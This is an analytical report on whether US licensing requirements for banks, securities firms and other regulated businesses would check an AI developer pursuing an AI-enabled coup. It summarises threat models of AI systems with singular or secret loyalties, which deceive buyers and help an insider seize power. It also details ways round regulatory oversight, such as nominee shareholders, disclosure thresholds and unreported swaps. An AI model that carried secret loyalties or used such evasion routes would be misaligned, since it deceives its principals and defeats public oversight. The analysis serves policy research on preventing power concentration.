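# Licensing requirements as a check on AI-enabled expansion into banking, securities, energy, defense and telecommunications

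## What is a licensing gate, and why would an AI developer meet one?

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes a country by using AI systems to do work that would otherwise take the help of thousands of people. Most proposals for preventing one concern how developers train and audit AI systems and who gets to use them. Licensing law is an older obstacle, mostly written without AI in mind. In the United States, with some exceptions, even a company with the best AI system in the world may not take deposits, handle other people's investments, sell wholesale electricity, do classified work or use licensed radio spectrum until a government agency agrees.

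Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case for worrying about such coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy. The report names three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers, officials and employees with AI systems that obey only them (singular loyalty). A developer could train systems that seem to serve their buyer but secretly work for someone else, and that pass this loyalty on to the systems they help build (secret loyalty). A few people could have sole use of systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking (exclusive access). The report assumes AI far stronger than any that existed when it came out in April 2025, but notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

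If everyone had the same powerful AI systems, rivals could keep one another in check. Forethought expects exclusive access to undermine that balance, both between AI companies and inside them. Rising costs reduce the number of competing companies (by one estimate in the report, the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027), and the first company whose AI can do AI research may pull far ahead of the rest. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and once progress speeds up, those months could amount to an enormous gap in capability. Inside the leading company, security rules may keep most employees away from the strongest systems while the chief executive insists on unrestricted, unmonitored use. If AI systems then take over the research as well, few employees will still know what the systems can do.

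In this report, an insider is a leader or employee who can use a frontier developer's unreleased systems. A private lead is the time during which one developer has a capability that others lack. It might last months or, if a government merged all frontier work into a single project, many years.

One five-sentence scenario in the report follows a company from leading in AI to staging a coup. Its AI automates AI development, then other mental work, then physical work. The company replaces its own staff, takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. The scenario doesn't mention bank examiners, power regulators or spectrum offices.

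### From capability to power

To turn AI capabilities into money, energy, military force or a communications network, a developer usually has to do business in a regulated industry. These industries have licensing gates, which are legal requirements to obtain a charter, registration, clearance or license before doing a given kind of business.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, concedes that very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions". It also lists the ordinary regulatory response among the reasons power might stay distributed. But it argues that existing checks suit a world that runs on human labor and where capabilities are fairly even, and that a rich enough actor might influence institutions or bypass them.

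The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on this kind of friction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that each step from a new AI method to a product to wide use has its own speed limit. In high-stakes uses, regulation often enforces that limit, as with the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. They also think the revocation of Cruise's license was a big part of why the self-driving car company fell behind its competitor Waymo.

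That evidence carries over to coups only in part. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and in a companion essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that an attacker does not need to go through the slow business of organizational adoption. An insider who means to hack his way to power files no application. (The same essay argues against licensing regimes for AI models. A licensing gate in banking or telecommunications is a different thing. It applies to the line of business, whether people or AI systems do the work.)

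The strength of the objection depends on the route to power. A head of state who has an automated army built to obey him needs no license, and neither does a hacker. A developer that hides loyalties in military systems would probably need a clearance to work on them, but Forethought warns that the crucial time to prevent such loyalties may come long before the military buys anything. Licensing gates matter most when a company builds up money and industry, as in the five-sentence scenario, but even then it could grow a great deal without needing a license. It can sell AI services without a bank charter, keep its revenue at an ordinary bank, buy power from a utility and rent capacity on another company's satellites.

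An AI developer meets a licensing gate when it wants to be the bank, power seller or network operator rather than the customer. One reason to become the provider is profit, since an AI system that trades well earns more if it can invest other people's savings as well as the developer's own cash. The other is independence. Suppliers can close a customer's account or cut off its service, so a company that expects resistance has good reason to own its suppliers.

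### Four kinds of permission, four effects

The broadest legal definition of a license stands in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the text of the federal statute on how agencies make rules and decisions. It covers permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters, memberships and any other form of agency permission, down to exemptions that a statute grants. In everyday regulatory use the words are narrower:

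- A charter is the government act that creates a bank and lets it operate. Before the charter there is no bank.
- A registration enters a firm on an agency's books and puts it under that agency's rules. The name suggests a formality, but the agency can often say no.
- A clearance is the government's finding that a person or a company may have access to classified information. It brings no contract with it.
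- A license, in the narrow sense, permits a particular activity on particular terms, such as transmitting on given frequencies.

In each case, the default is refusal. The people behind a business can apply for a charter, a registration or a license, but a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*, a legal reference page, gives the general rule that an applicant must prove eligibility to the agency's satisfaction. A developer that chooses not to disclose its owners will not get the license.

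At a licensing gate, a regulator can delay an applicant, require it to disclose information, impose conditions on it or refuse it a license. In practice, any of these can happen without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

An agency can delay a business without making a decision, because the business cannot open until the agency acts. The wait does the most harm when the applicant's advantage is temporary, as a private lead is. The National Archives text includes an agency's "failure to act" in its definition of agency action, and courts can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but a lawsuit also takes time.

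Disclosure acts as a check even when the agency grants the license, because the application tells the agency about the company's owners, finances and business plans. Parts of the application are often made public too. But the agency learns only what it asks about, and that usually doesn't include what an unreleased model can do.

An agency can grant a license with conditions. It might require more capital, or separation between the new business and its parent, and the conditions continue to apply after the business opens. Under the statute, "licensing" includes limiting, suspending and revoking a license as well as granting one, so a company can still lose its license or have it restricted after approval.

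Refusal is the bluntest effect and the one where the agency has the least freedom. The agency can deny a license only on grounds in its own statute, and those grounds seldom include that a person already has too much power.

### Control, beneficial owners and nominees

For every license, regulators need to determine who is really applying, so they look at who controls the applicant. Control is the power to direct a company by votes, contract or influence, but each regulator defines it differently. Under the federal statute on companies that own banks, as published by the Federal Reserve, a company controls a bank if it owns or has power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of a majority of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve Board finds, after a hearing, that it exercises a controlling influence over management or policies. The copy of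 the statute at GovInfo also includes a presumption that a company with less than 5 percent of the voting shares does not have control.

Suppose a founder wholly owns an AI company. The company holds 4 percent of a small bank's voting shares in its own name. Three lawyers each hold another 8 percent, which they bought with the company's money and vote as the company tells them. Nobody on the bank's list of shareholders has more than 8 percent.

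The lawyers are nominee owners because they hold stakes in their own names for someone else. The founder is the beneficial owner, the person who benefits from or directs a stake regardless of whose name it is in. The company has control because the 25 percent test includes shares that a company votes "acting through one or more other persons", which brings its total to 28 percent (4 plus three stakes of 8).

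The arithmetic is easy once someone knows about the arrangement. Open Ownership is a group that works on registers of companies' true owners. Its *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* notes that many nominee arrangements have legitimate business purposes, so the presence of a nominee proves little, and that a false statement about who the beneficial owner is can be hard to expose. The definition of control does not settle whether an examiner would ever connect the three lawyers in practice.

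### The five agencies and what they look for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, charters national banks. States charter other banks, and the Federal Reserve oversees companies that control banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission registers brokers and the larger investment advisers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authorizes wholesale sales of electricity across most of the country. For most companies that want classified work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether to grant a facility clearance, the clearance for the company as a whole. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses private use of the radio spectrum, including by satellites.

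Congress and its agencies wanted these bodies to prevent bank failures, stop brokers from cheating, keep power prices fair, protect secrets and limit radio interference. None of them exists to stop anyone from taking over a country, so any check on AI-enabled power is a by-product.

A developer with a private lead in AI could offer an examiner ample capital, a careful business plan and expert systems to carry it out. An official who looks for weak finances, dishonesty or incompetence has no obvious ground for turning away an ambitious founder who shows none of them. A couple of rules come closer to addressing concentrated power. The limits on combining banks with other lines of business stem partly from an old American fear of concentrated economic power, and FERC assesses whether a seller has market power before it permits negotiated prices. But FERC assesses power only in electricity markets,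 so an applicant could pass while holding a dangerous lead in AI.

### Why a person has to sign

The feature of these gates that bears most directly on the coup argument may be that they require people to take part in the paperwork. Organizers, directors and senior officers of a proposed national bank generally submit reports on their own careers and finances. A brokerage's registration form names its main owners and executives, and a person signs it. The senior manager of a company with a facility clearance normally has to hold a personal clearance as well, which an AI system cannot do. FERC and the FCC require signatures on applications. An AI system cannot serve a prison sentence, but a person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency commits a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

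In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Davidson explains that people who try to grab power today rely on many human helpers, which constrains them. They need justifications that supporters can rally behind, and they cannot be too brazen. Sufficiently powerful AI could replace the helpers and so remove the constraint. To get through a licensing gate, however, a developer that has automated nearly all its work would still need a handful of humans. Each of them has to know something about the business and has a personal reason not to lie, and any of them can resign or talk to the agency.

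But a handful of people is far fewer than a workforce, and the insider chooses them. He may sign some of the forms himself, and he may appoint people who do as he says. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), guidance from a Caribbean financial regulator, describes nominee directors, who carry out the routine functions of a company director on someone else's instructions. Even an honest signer may be of limited use, because a signature usually vouches for the facts to the best of the signer's knowledge, and the signer may know little if AI systems kept the books and drafted the filing.

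The licensing agency's human examiners are also a safeguard. An examiner who finds an answer evasive can ask again, which delays the application. This depends on the government keeping people in those jobs, and Forethought counts civil servants among the people a head of state could replace with loyal AI systems.

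## How long does it take to open a bank, and what must its owners disclose?

To open a national bank, organizers need a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). If the bank will take ordinary deposits, it also needs insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A company that wants to own such a bank usually needs the Federal Reserve's approval. In 2025 and 2026, most applicants got a first answer from the OCC in about four months. The few that went on to final approval took another four to ten months.

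### From the first meeting to opening day

Organizers usually talk to officials before they file, and the law firm Venable's guide *National Trust Bank Charters* (2026) lists these informal discussions as the first step. Max Bonici, a lawyer interviewed in Stewart's *Applicants Race To Secure National Bank Charters* (2026), thinks an early conversation shows that a company is serious and lets the OCC get to know its business model. The FDIC will also comment on a draft application within 60 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Announces New Deposit Insurance Application Process*. Time spent on these discussions and on the draft review doesn't count toward the official targets.

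Organizers file the formal application on a single form that the banking agencies share, and attach a business plan and financial projections. They also publish a notice in a newspaper, after which anyone has 30 days to send comments to the OCC. An existing state institution that converts to a national bank skips the notice and comment period. The OCC posts the public part of each new bank's application in *Digital Assets Licensing Applications*, its list of pending cases, but doesn't post conversion applications because the public has no right to comment on them.

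OCC staff review the paperwork and carry out field investigations, which can include interviews with employees and vendors, according to Mondaq's *The OCC's "Wise" Decision*. If they find the proposal sound, the OCC grants preliminary conditional approval. The organizers can then set up the bank as a legal entity and start preparing to open, but the bank can't do any banking yet.

Mercury, a financial technology company that offers accounts and cards to small businesses through partner banks, wants to open its own bank. The OCC conditionally approved the bank in a 2026 letter, *Corporate Decision #1372*. The approval expires unless Mercury raises at least $300 million in capital within 12 months of the letter, by April 24, 2027, and opens the bank within 18 months. The OCC says it opposes extensions except in extreme circumstances. For its first three years, the bank must also keep a Tier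 1 leverage ratio of at least 10 percent, or roughly $10 of its owners' money for every $100 of assets.

Before opening, Mercury must hire an outside auditor, adopt policies against money laundering and bad lending, and have an independent reviewer test the security of its online platform. It must also give examiners a full description of its computer systems, vendors and contingency plans, and wait for them to say they have no objection. It must ask the OCC in writing for a final examination at least 60 days before it plans to open. The OCC can change or withdraw the conditional approval until it grants final approval.

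Two of the conditions would matter more to an ambitious AI developer than the capital requirement. Until the end of its third year, Mercury's bank must give 60 days' notice of any significant change to its business plan and get the OCC's written consent. Until the end of its second year, it needs a letter of no objection before it appoints a director or senior executive, and the OCC does not have to answer within 90 days. These conditions would legally prevent an insider from quickly changing the bank's stated purpose or putting his own people in charge. The OCC can enforce both conditions, but they expire, and an examiner who reviews a new plan will judge it as a bank's business plan.

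Deposit insurance is a separate decision. In its announcement on Augustus National Bank, a planned Dallas bank for AI and digital-asset companies, the FDIC (2026) lists seven factors that it weighs by law:

- the bank's financial history and condition
- its capital
- its earnings prospects
- the character and fitness of its management
- the risk to the insurance fund
- the needs of the community
- whether the bank's legal powers fit the purposes of the deposit insurance statute

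Only the fourth is about people. The FDIC's approval lapses if Augustus does not open within 12 months.

The FDIC has since reorganized its review to match the OCC's. Under the FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), an applicant that meets the requirements gets a contingent authorization within 120 days and full approval during the following 12 months. The new timetable covers applications received after August 15, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The faster process may save less time than it seems to. Mondaq's *Bank Charter Update* (2026) argues that it moves work to the months before filing, because applicants can no longer fill gaps through rounds of questions from the regulator.

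Finally, a national bank has to apply for stock in its regional Federal Reserve Bank, which makes it a member of the Federal Reserve System. A full-service bank's parent company must also apply to the Federal Reserve to become a bank holding company. Mercury's parent was applying when the OCC wrote its letter.

### Official targets and real times

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, has said he wants the OCC to decide charter applications within 120 days. American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026), a running list of cases, reported in April that the OCC had met this target for most applications of the previous six months. VALT Bank, a digital business bank in Idaho, received conditional approval 120 days after it applied.

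| Bank | Applied | OCC's first decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erebor (full service) | July 2025 | Conditional approval, October 15, 2025 | Deposit insurance approved December 2025, charter granted February 2026 |
| Mercury (full service) | December 2025 | Conditional approval, April 24, 2026 | In April 2026, FDIC and Federal Reserve approvals still to come |
| Augustus (full service) | December 2025 | Conditional approval, May 8, 2026 | Deposit insurance approved July 31, 2026; still meeting conditions on August 7 |
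| Coinbase (trust bank) | Fall 2025 | Conditional approval, April 2, 2026 | Final approval in early November 2026 |
| Catena (trust bank) | May 18, 2026 | Conditional approval, September 18, 2026 | Conditions to meet before opening |
| Wise (trust bank) | June 2025 | Denial, July 21, 2026 | Plans to apply again |

In the table, a trust bank is a bank that holds and manages assets for other people. It normally has no deposit insurance, so it does not have to apply to the FDIC.

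Mercury announced its approval on April 27, three days after the date of the letter. The Paypers reported at the time that it still needed approval from the other two agencies. Augustus is further along. It applied in December 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026), and had its deposit insurance by the end of July. *German payment startup is close to launching US bank* (Lucy, 2026) reports that it was still working through the OCC's conditions a week later. It also needed the Federal Reserve's approval before it could open, according to Stablecoin Insider's *FDIC Clears Augustus National Bank, Advancing a Charter Built Around Stablecoin Settlement* (2026). Eight months after applying, Augustus had two of its three main approvals and had not yet opened.

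Matthew Bisanz, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, gave Stewart a longer estimate. He said that, in general, conditional approval can take six to eight months and final approval another year, for a total of 18 to 20 months. Recent cases have been faster at both stages. Erebor, a bank founded by Peter Thiel, Palmer Luckey and other technology figures to serve AI, defense and manufacturing companies, received its charter about seven months after it applied. Circle, which issues a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar), received final approval on July 10, 2026, about seven months after its conditional approval, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC's Recent Charter Approvals Signal Momentum for Digital-Asset Bank Charters* (2026). PYMNTS's *Ripple Gets OCC’s OK to Launch National Trust Bank* (2026) reports that Ripple, another stablecoin issuer, received conditional approval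 in the same month as Circle but did not receive final approval until late October.

These examples probably make the process look faster than it is, because any bank that won conditional approval in late 2025 or in 2026 and has already finished must have been quick. In November, PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gets OCC’s Blessing to Launch Trust Bank* (2026) reported that only a handful of the many digital-asset firms with preliminary approval had obtained a full charter. Erebor is also the only full-service bank among those that finished, since Circle, Ripple and Coinbase chose trust banks. An AI developer that applied for a full-service charter today might reasonably plan for between Erebor's seven months and Bisanz's year and a half, plus preparation time.

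PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026) reports that the OCC received 40 applications for new charters in the 18 months to August 2026, compared with 48 in the 14 years from 2011 through 2024. Many applicants want to finish the process while the current administration is in office. In the European Union, authorities must decide on a banking license within six months of receiving a complete application, and in any case within twelve months of the first filing.

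### What organizers, directors and large shareholders must disclose

Every organizer, proposed director and senior executive must submit an Interagency Biographical and Financial Report and a fingerprint card. The same applies to any individual who will own or control at least 10 percent of the bank's stock, and to shareholders acting in concert who together reach 10 percent. The biographical half of the report covers their education, career, other business interests, and any criminal charges, bankruptcies or disciplinary action by regulators. The financial half covers what they own, owe and earn. Officials can compare the answers with FBI fingerprint records, credit reports and other regulators' files.

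The organizers must also describe in the application any business that insiders or large shareholders do with the bank or its parent. For each of these people, they must state the number of shares, the planned investment and the amount borrowed, directly or indirectly, to pay for it, and explain how the borrower will service the debt. A nominee would have difficulty answering these questions because someone else supplied the money for his shares.

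In the earlier example, a founder's company bought bank shares through three lawyers, each with 8 percent. If they did the same at a new bank, each lawyer would be below the 10 percent threshold and would not file his own report. As a group they would hold 24 percent and have to report, but the OCC would know to ask for that report only if someone admitted, or an investigator discovered, that they were acting together.

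Directors must also meet citizenship and residency rules, although the OCC can waive them. The law requires a majority of a national bank's directors to live in the bank's state or within a hundred miles of its office. Mercury got a waiver for its whole board. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1374* (2026) shows that Augustus, which grew out of a German payment company, requested waivers of both the citizenship and residency rules. A developer whose leaders all live in San Francisco could apply for a bank in Texas without much worry about the residency rule.

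### What outsiders could read about a bank for AI agents

Most new banks have a single shareholder, the company that sponsors them. Finding the people who stand to gain requires knowing who owns the sponsor, and the public can see much less of that information than the regulator can.

Catena Labs is a startup that builds accounts, payments and spending controls for AI agents (AI systems that act on a customer's behalf). Its chief executive, Sean Neville, co-founded Circle. On May 18, 2026, the company applied to charter a trust bank in New York. Catena Labs' *Charter Application and Confidential Treatment Request for Catena Trust Bank, National Association* (2026) has a public volume and a confidential one.

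The public volume lists the names and home towns of the five organizers, and the names and career histories of three of the five directors. The other two board seats and the post of chief financial officer were still empty. The bank would hold and convert dollars, securities and digital assets, and manage investments. It would deal with customers only electronically, have no deposit insurance and not lend to the public. The volume also includes assurances that the New York office will be accessible to people with disabilities and won't affect any historic building.

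The confidential volume contains most of what would help someone judge the bank, including the business plan, the amount of capital, the biographical and financial reports, the computer systems, the outside vendors and the anti-money-laundering program. Many of the public answers are just references to sections of the confidential business plan.

Ownership information is also split between the public and confidential volumes. The public volume names Catena Labs, a Delaware corporation, as the bank's sole shareholder, but the full organizational chart is confidential. Outsiders had to learn from the press that the venture capital firms a16z and Acrew Capital had led a $30 million investment in Catena Labs, which National Mortgage News reported alongside the application. The OCC had both volumes and knew far more than any journalist or competitor. A company can therefore meet the disclosure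 requirement while telling the public very little about who owns it.

Even the regulator receives limited information. The application's section on information systems covers architecture, flowcharts, security, independent testing and budgets, but has no question about the abilities of the AI models that the parent company develops.

In a public comment, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group for small banks, urged the OCC to deny the charter. According to ICBA's *Objection to the Charter Application of Catena Trust Bank* (2026), approval would stretch the legal powers of trust banks, give Catena an unfair advantage over ordinary banks and bring new risks from digital assets into the banking system. The group's summary of its letter doesn't mention AI agents. The OCC granted conditional approval on September 18 (Lucy, *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust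 bank charters*, 2026), 123 days after Catena applied.

### Returned and denied applications

With so many applications arriving, the OCC warned banks and would-be banks in *Filing Decision Process* (June 2026) that it will return an application that lacks necessary information before starting any real work on it. Reasons for returning one include a missing biographical or financial report, a new product that the organizers have not defined in detail, or a new product without a worked-out plan for managing its risks. Some advisers suspected that applicants were using AI to write their filings. A returned application gets no decision, so the organizers have to start again and get no credit for the time they have already waited.

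In a change from usual practice, the OCC also announced that it planned to publish every denial. Agencies have almost always warned weak applicants in private so that they could withdraw without embarrassment, as Seay (2026) reports for S&P Global. The number of past denials is therefore a poor measure of how many applicants failed.

The new policy first affected Wise, a money-transfer company based in London, which had applied in June 2025 to open a trust bank in Austin, Texas. Less than a month after applying, its American business agreed to a $4.2 million penalty and an order from several state regulators over weak controls against money laundering, including late reports of suspicious activity. The OCC refused the application on July 21, 2026, more than a year after Wise submitted it.

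The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026) lists what the agency considers when it evaluates a new bank. The organizers should know banking law, and the managers and directors should be competent in the services the bank will offer. The bank needs enough capital, a reasonable prospect of profit, safe operations and a name that isn't misleading. When an existing holding company sponsors a bank, the OCC looks mainly at the sponsor's resources and record.

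Wise's application failed partly because the proposed bank would have relied on its parent's anti-money-laundering controls, which the OCC judged inadequate for a group that moves billions of dollars a year. The OCC also found that the proposed managers and directors had too little experience with these controls and with fiduciary work, which means managing assets for others. It described the state orders as important but not decisive. Prescott Ford, a former OCC examiner, similarly told Seay that the OCC would hardly have needed over a year if the orders alone had settled the matter.

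In August the OCC turned down bunq, a Dutch online bank that wanted a full-service American charter. It cited an unrealistic business model, inexperienced managers and unresolved questions about capital. The proposed chief executive knew little about American banking law, and he planned to work part-time and spend most of the year abroad.

Refusal can be costly, but it isn't final. Wise's London shares fell by as much as 11 percent on the day news of its refusal came out. The OCC invited Wise to fix the problems and apply again, and Wise plans to file under the new federal law on stablecoins. Accounts differ on whether it still wants a trust bank, though Banking Dive reports that it does.

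A leading AI developer could easily supply the capital and hire experienced bankers. If it had broken rules in its main business, that record would be harder to fix and would be part of its application, as Wise's was.

### May an AI company own a bank at all?

A sponsor that passes the OCC's tests may still face limits under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which separates banking from commerce. Once a company controls a bank, it and everything else it controls may, with limited exceptions, engage only in banking and closely related activities. A company that qualifies as a financial holding company, the status Mercury's parent is seeking, may add other financial business such as insurance and securities. Selling general-purpose AI systems to hospitals, software firms and armies fits none of these categories, so a frontier developer can't control a full-service bank for long and keep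 its main business.

The Bank Holding Company Act gives a new bank holding company two years to drop the businesses it may not keep, and the Federal Reserve can extend this by up to three more. In principle, that could cover a developer's entire private lead. But the developer would first need the Federal Reserve's consent to become a holding company, and a company with no credible plan to give up its AI business seems unlikely to get it.

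A developer could instead try to avoid controlling the bank, but keeping its stake under 25 percent does not guarantee that. For stakes between 5 and 25 percent, the Federal Reserve considers the whole relationship. The larger the stake, the fewer directors, shared executives and business contracts the developer can have with the bank before the Federal Reserve presumes control. It might well presume control if a developer with a 20 percent stake also ran the bank's AI systems.

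Founders have a bigger opening, because the Act restricts companies, not individuals. Someone who owns most of an AI developer may also own a bank in his own name, and the ban on mixing banking and commerce does not stop him if he pays with his own money and keeps the two businesses formally separate. He would still have to file the biographical and financial reports. If the developer paid for the shares or directed the bank through him, the Federal Reserve could find that the developer controlled the bank.

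The other ways around the ban depend on what counts as a bank. Under the Act, a bank is an institution that has federal deposit insurance, or one that both takes deposits payable on demand and makes commercial loans. An uninsured trust bank that makes no commercial loans does not meet this definition, so its parent does not become a bank holding company and can be in any line of business. Catena's form lists the holding company's name as "n/a". Credit card banks, which take very few deposits, have a separate exemption.

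Industrial loan companies are the most generous exception. States, chiefly Utah, charter them, and a commercial company can own one that takes insured deposits and makes loans. PayPal applied for one in December 2025. The FDIC, not the OCC, makes the federal decision on a new one. Its new two-phase procedure is the same for every type of charter, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) sees no sign in it that the agency disfavors industrial loan companies.

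So an AI company may own certain kinds of bank. A trust bank is the easier choice if the company wants to hold and move money but not lend it. Wise, which reaches American payment systems through other banks, hoped that a trust bank would qualify for a Federal Reserve account and make it less dependent on them. An AI developer that feared losing its bank accounts would have the same reason to apply for a trust charter. But the charter does not include a Federal Reserve account, so the developer would have to apply for that separately.

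## What can a firm trade without a securities license?

A company can trade stocks with its own money as soon as a broker opens an account for it, whereas it needs a charter before it can take deposits. American securities law requires a license mainly from firms that handle other people's orders or money. A firm that risks only its own money can generally trade as much as it can afford, by any method, though it must report large trades and holdings and obey the same bans on fraud and manipulation as everyone else. If a developer privately has a better AI system than its competitors, trading may therefore be the quickest way to make money from it.

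### Dealers and traders

A broker carries out securities trades for other people and must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dealers and traders both trade for themselves, but only dealers have to register. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a dealer as a person "engaged in the business of buying and selling securities" for its own account. The definition excludes traders, who buy and sell securities for themselves but "not as a part of a regular business".

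Read literally, the exclusion wouldn't help a firm that trades for a living, but in practice the SEC has looked at how a firm deals with other people. According to the SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008), a firm may have to register if it advertises, does business with the public, quotes prices to buyers and sellers, underwrites new securities, or gives investors advice or credit. Many firms that trade only their owners' money have long relied on this distinction to stay unregistered, as the National Law Review notes.

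In February 2024 the SEC adopted two rules that significantly narrowed the exception for traders, according to WilmerHale's *US District Court Vacates Controversial Dealer Rules* (2024). A firm would have become a dealer if it regularly offered both to buy and to sell the same security near the best available price. It would also have become one if it earned most of its revenue from the gap between buying and selling prices, or from payments that trading venues make for such offers. Neither test required the firm to have customers. A developer whose AI system traded the company's own cash at high speed could easily have met one of them.

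The rules lasted nine months, until the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas struck them down in November 2024. In *Crypto Freedom Alliance of Texas v. SEC* (2024), the court held that the SEC had exceeded its authority and objected that the rule "de facto removes the distinction" between traders and dealers, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *US District Court Strikes Down SEC "Dealer Rule"*. The SEC appealed on January 17, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. A few weeks later, under new leadership, it asked to drop the appeal and gave no reason, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules* (2025).

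That leaves some doubt about whether a firm without customers can be a dealer. McDermott's *SEC's Dealer Rule Vacated* warns that the SEC's older guidance still applies. The SEC had also cited two decisions of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, as proof that it can. The Texas court read those decisions as limited to their facts, but a judge elsewhere might read them more broadly. Still, a developer that trades with its own money, makes no market and has no customers is very probably not a dealer.

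### An AI developer trades $1 billion of its own

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model a brokerage account and $1 billion of the company's cash. Nobody has to approve this, and the developer doesn't need to register as an investment adviser because it has no clients. It does have to file reports once its trades and holdings pass certain sizes.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Who can read it |
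|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13H (large trader) | Trades of $20 million in a day or $200 million in a month in US-listed stocks and options | Generally 10 days | The SEC |
| Form 13F (quarterly holdings) | $100 million of US-listed stocks and similar securities at the end of any month | 45 days after the end of the year, then after each quarter | The public |
| Schedule 13D or 13G (5 percent ownership) | More than 5 percent of a public company's voting shares | Usually five business days | The public |

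If the model buys $50 million of stock on its first morning, the developer becomes a large trader and must name its affiliates, senior officers and brokers on Form 13H. The SEC assigns the developer an identification number, which it must give to each broker. The agency can then request the developer's trades from the brokers and see what the model bought and when. The form requires only a general description of the trading strategy, so the SEC would not learn how the model makes decisions or how capable it is.

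Form 13F is a list of holdings. If the developer passes $100 million in March, its first list isn't due until the following February. The lists leave out short sales (bets that a price will fall), futures and most bonds. A model that sold everything before the end of each quarter would have nothing to list, even if it had traded billions of dollars during the quarter.

Suppose the model spends $120 million on 6 percent of a chipmaker worth $2 billion. In a Schedule 13D, the buyer must identify itself and the people who control it, and disclose where the money came from and the purpose of the purchase. A buyer with no plan to influence the company can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G instead. Schedule 13D is the most useful of these reports for anyone worried about a developer gaining power over other companies, because the buyer must disclose its intentions.

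But the 5 percent rule applies to voting shares. A contract with a bank that pays out when a stock rises, but carries no votes, generally doesn't count toward the 5 percent. Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021, built most of its very large positions through such contracts, which did not appear in public filings.

A company that holds too many investments can also fall under the Investment Company Act of 1940. It may generally count as an investment company once stocks and similar investments exceed 40 percent of its assets, excluding cash and government securities. A developer with $10 billion in chips, buildings and other business assets would reach that threshold with about $6.7 billion of investments. It would then have to register and accept limits on borrowing and on deals with insiders, unless it qualified for an exemption. Some private companies are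 exempt, such as those with no more than 100 owners and no public sale of their shares.

Below that limit, money that investors put into the developer belongs to the developer. A company that raises billions of dollars by selling shares can trade with the proceeds, and its shareholders are not its advisory clients.

### The broker checks every order

The developer normally has to go through a broker to send orders to a stock exchange. Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, the broker must run automatic checks on each order before it reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that would break certain trading rules. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so it can't hand them to a customer who wants more speed. The broker's chief executive must certify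 every year that the controls meet the rule.

In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the market access rule.

A broker's controls could therefore stop a malfunctioning model within seconds, far faster than any agency could. A model that works as intended is harder to stop, because it can build a large position through thousands of modest, lawful orders that each pass the controls. The developer can also split its trading among several brokers so that none of them sees the whole position, although the SEC can reconstruct it using the large-trader number.

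### The developer takes on $10 billion from clients

The developer might want clients because the fees are large. If the model earns 20 percent a year, the developer's own $1 billion brings in $200 million. At the same rate, $10 billion of clients' money would gain $2 billion. If the developer kept a fifth of those gains, as hedge fund managers commonly do, it would earn another $400 million.

A developer with a very good trading model would have less need for clients. At 20 percent a year, $1 billion takes between 12 and 13 years to become $10 billion. If the model could double the developer's money every year, that would take three years and four months, and the developer wouldn't need a license. Large orders move prices against the buyer, though, and returns usually shrink as the sums grow. Even so, the requirement to register holds back a developer with a modest advantage more than one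 with an overwhelming advantage, although the latter is the greater concern for preventing a coup.

To manage the $10 billion, the developer must register with the SEC as an investment adviser on Form ADV. The SEC then has 45 days to grant the registration or begin proceedings to refuse it. The form lists the executives, direct owners with at least 5 percent and, generally, indirect owners with at least 25 percent. It also covers disciplinary history, money under management and conflicts of interest. Almost all of it is public, so outsiders can learn more about an adviser's owners than about those of Catena's proposed bank.

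Form ADV includes a brochure in which the adviser explains its investment methods and their risks. A developer could probably meet this requirement by stating that it uses machine learning to choose securities and that its models may fail. It doesn't have to submit the model or prove that the strategy works. SEC examiners can inspect the firm's records and ask harder questions after it registers, when it is already in business.

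If the developer puts the clients' money into a hedge fund, it also has to send the SEC a confidential report, Form PF, on the fund's size, borrowing and investments. Under the SEC's guide, people who find investors for a fund may have to register as brokers. A company's own employees can sell its securities without registering only under certain conditions, including that they earn no commissions. The developer's reports on holdings and 5 percent stakes would also include shares it manages for clients.

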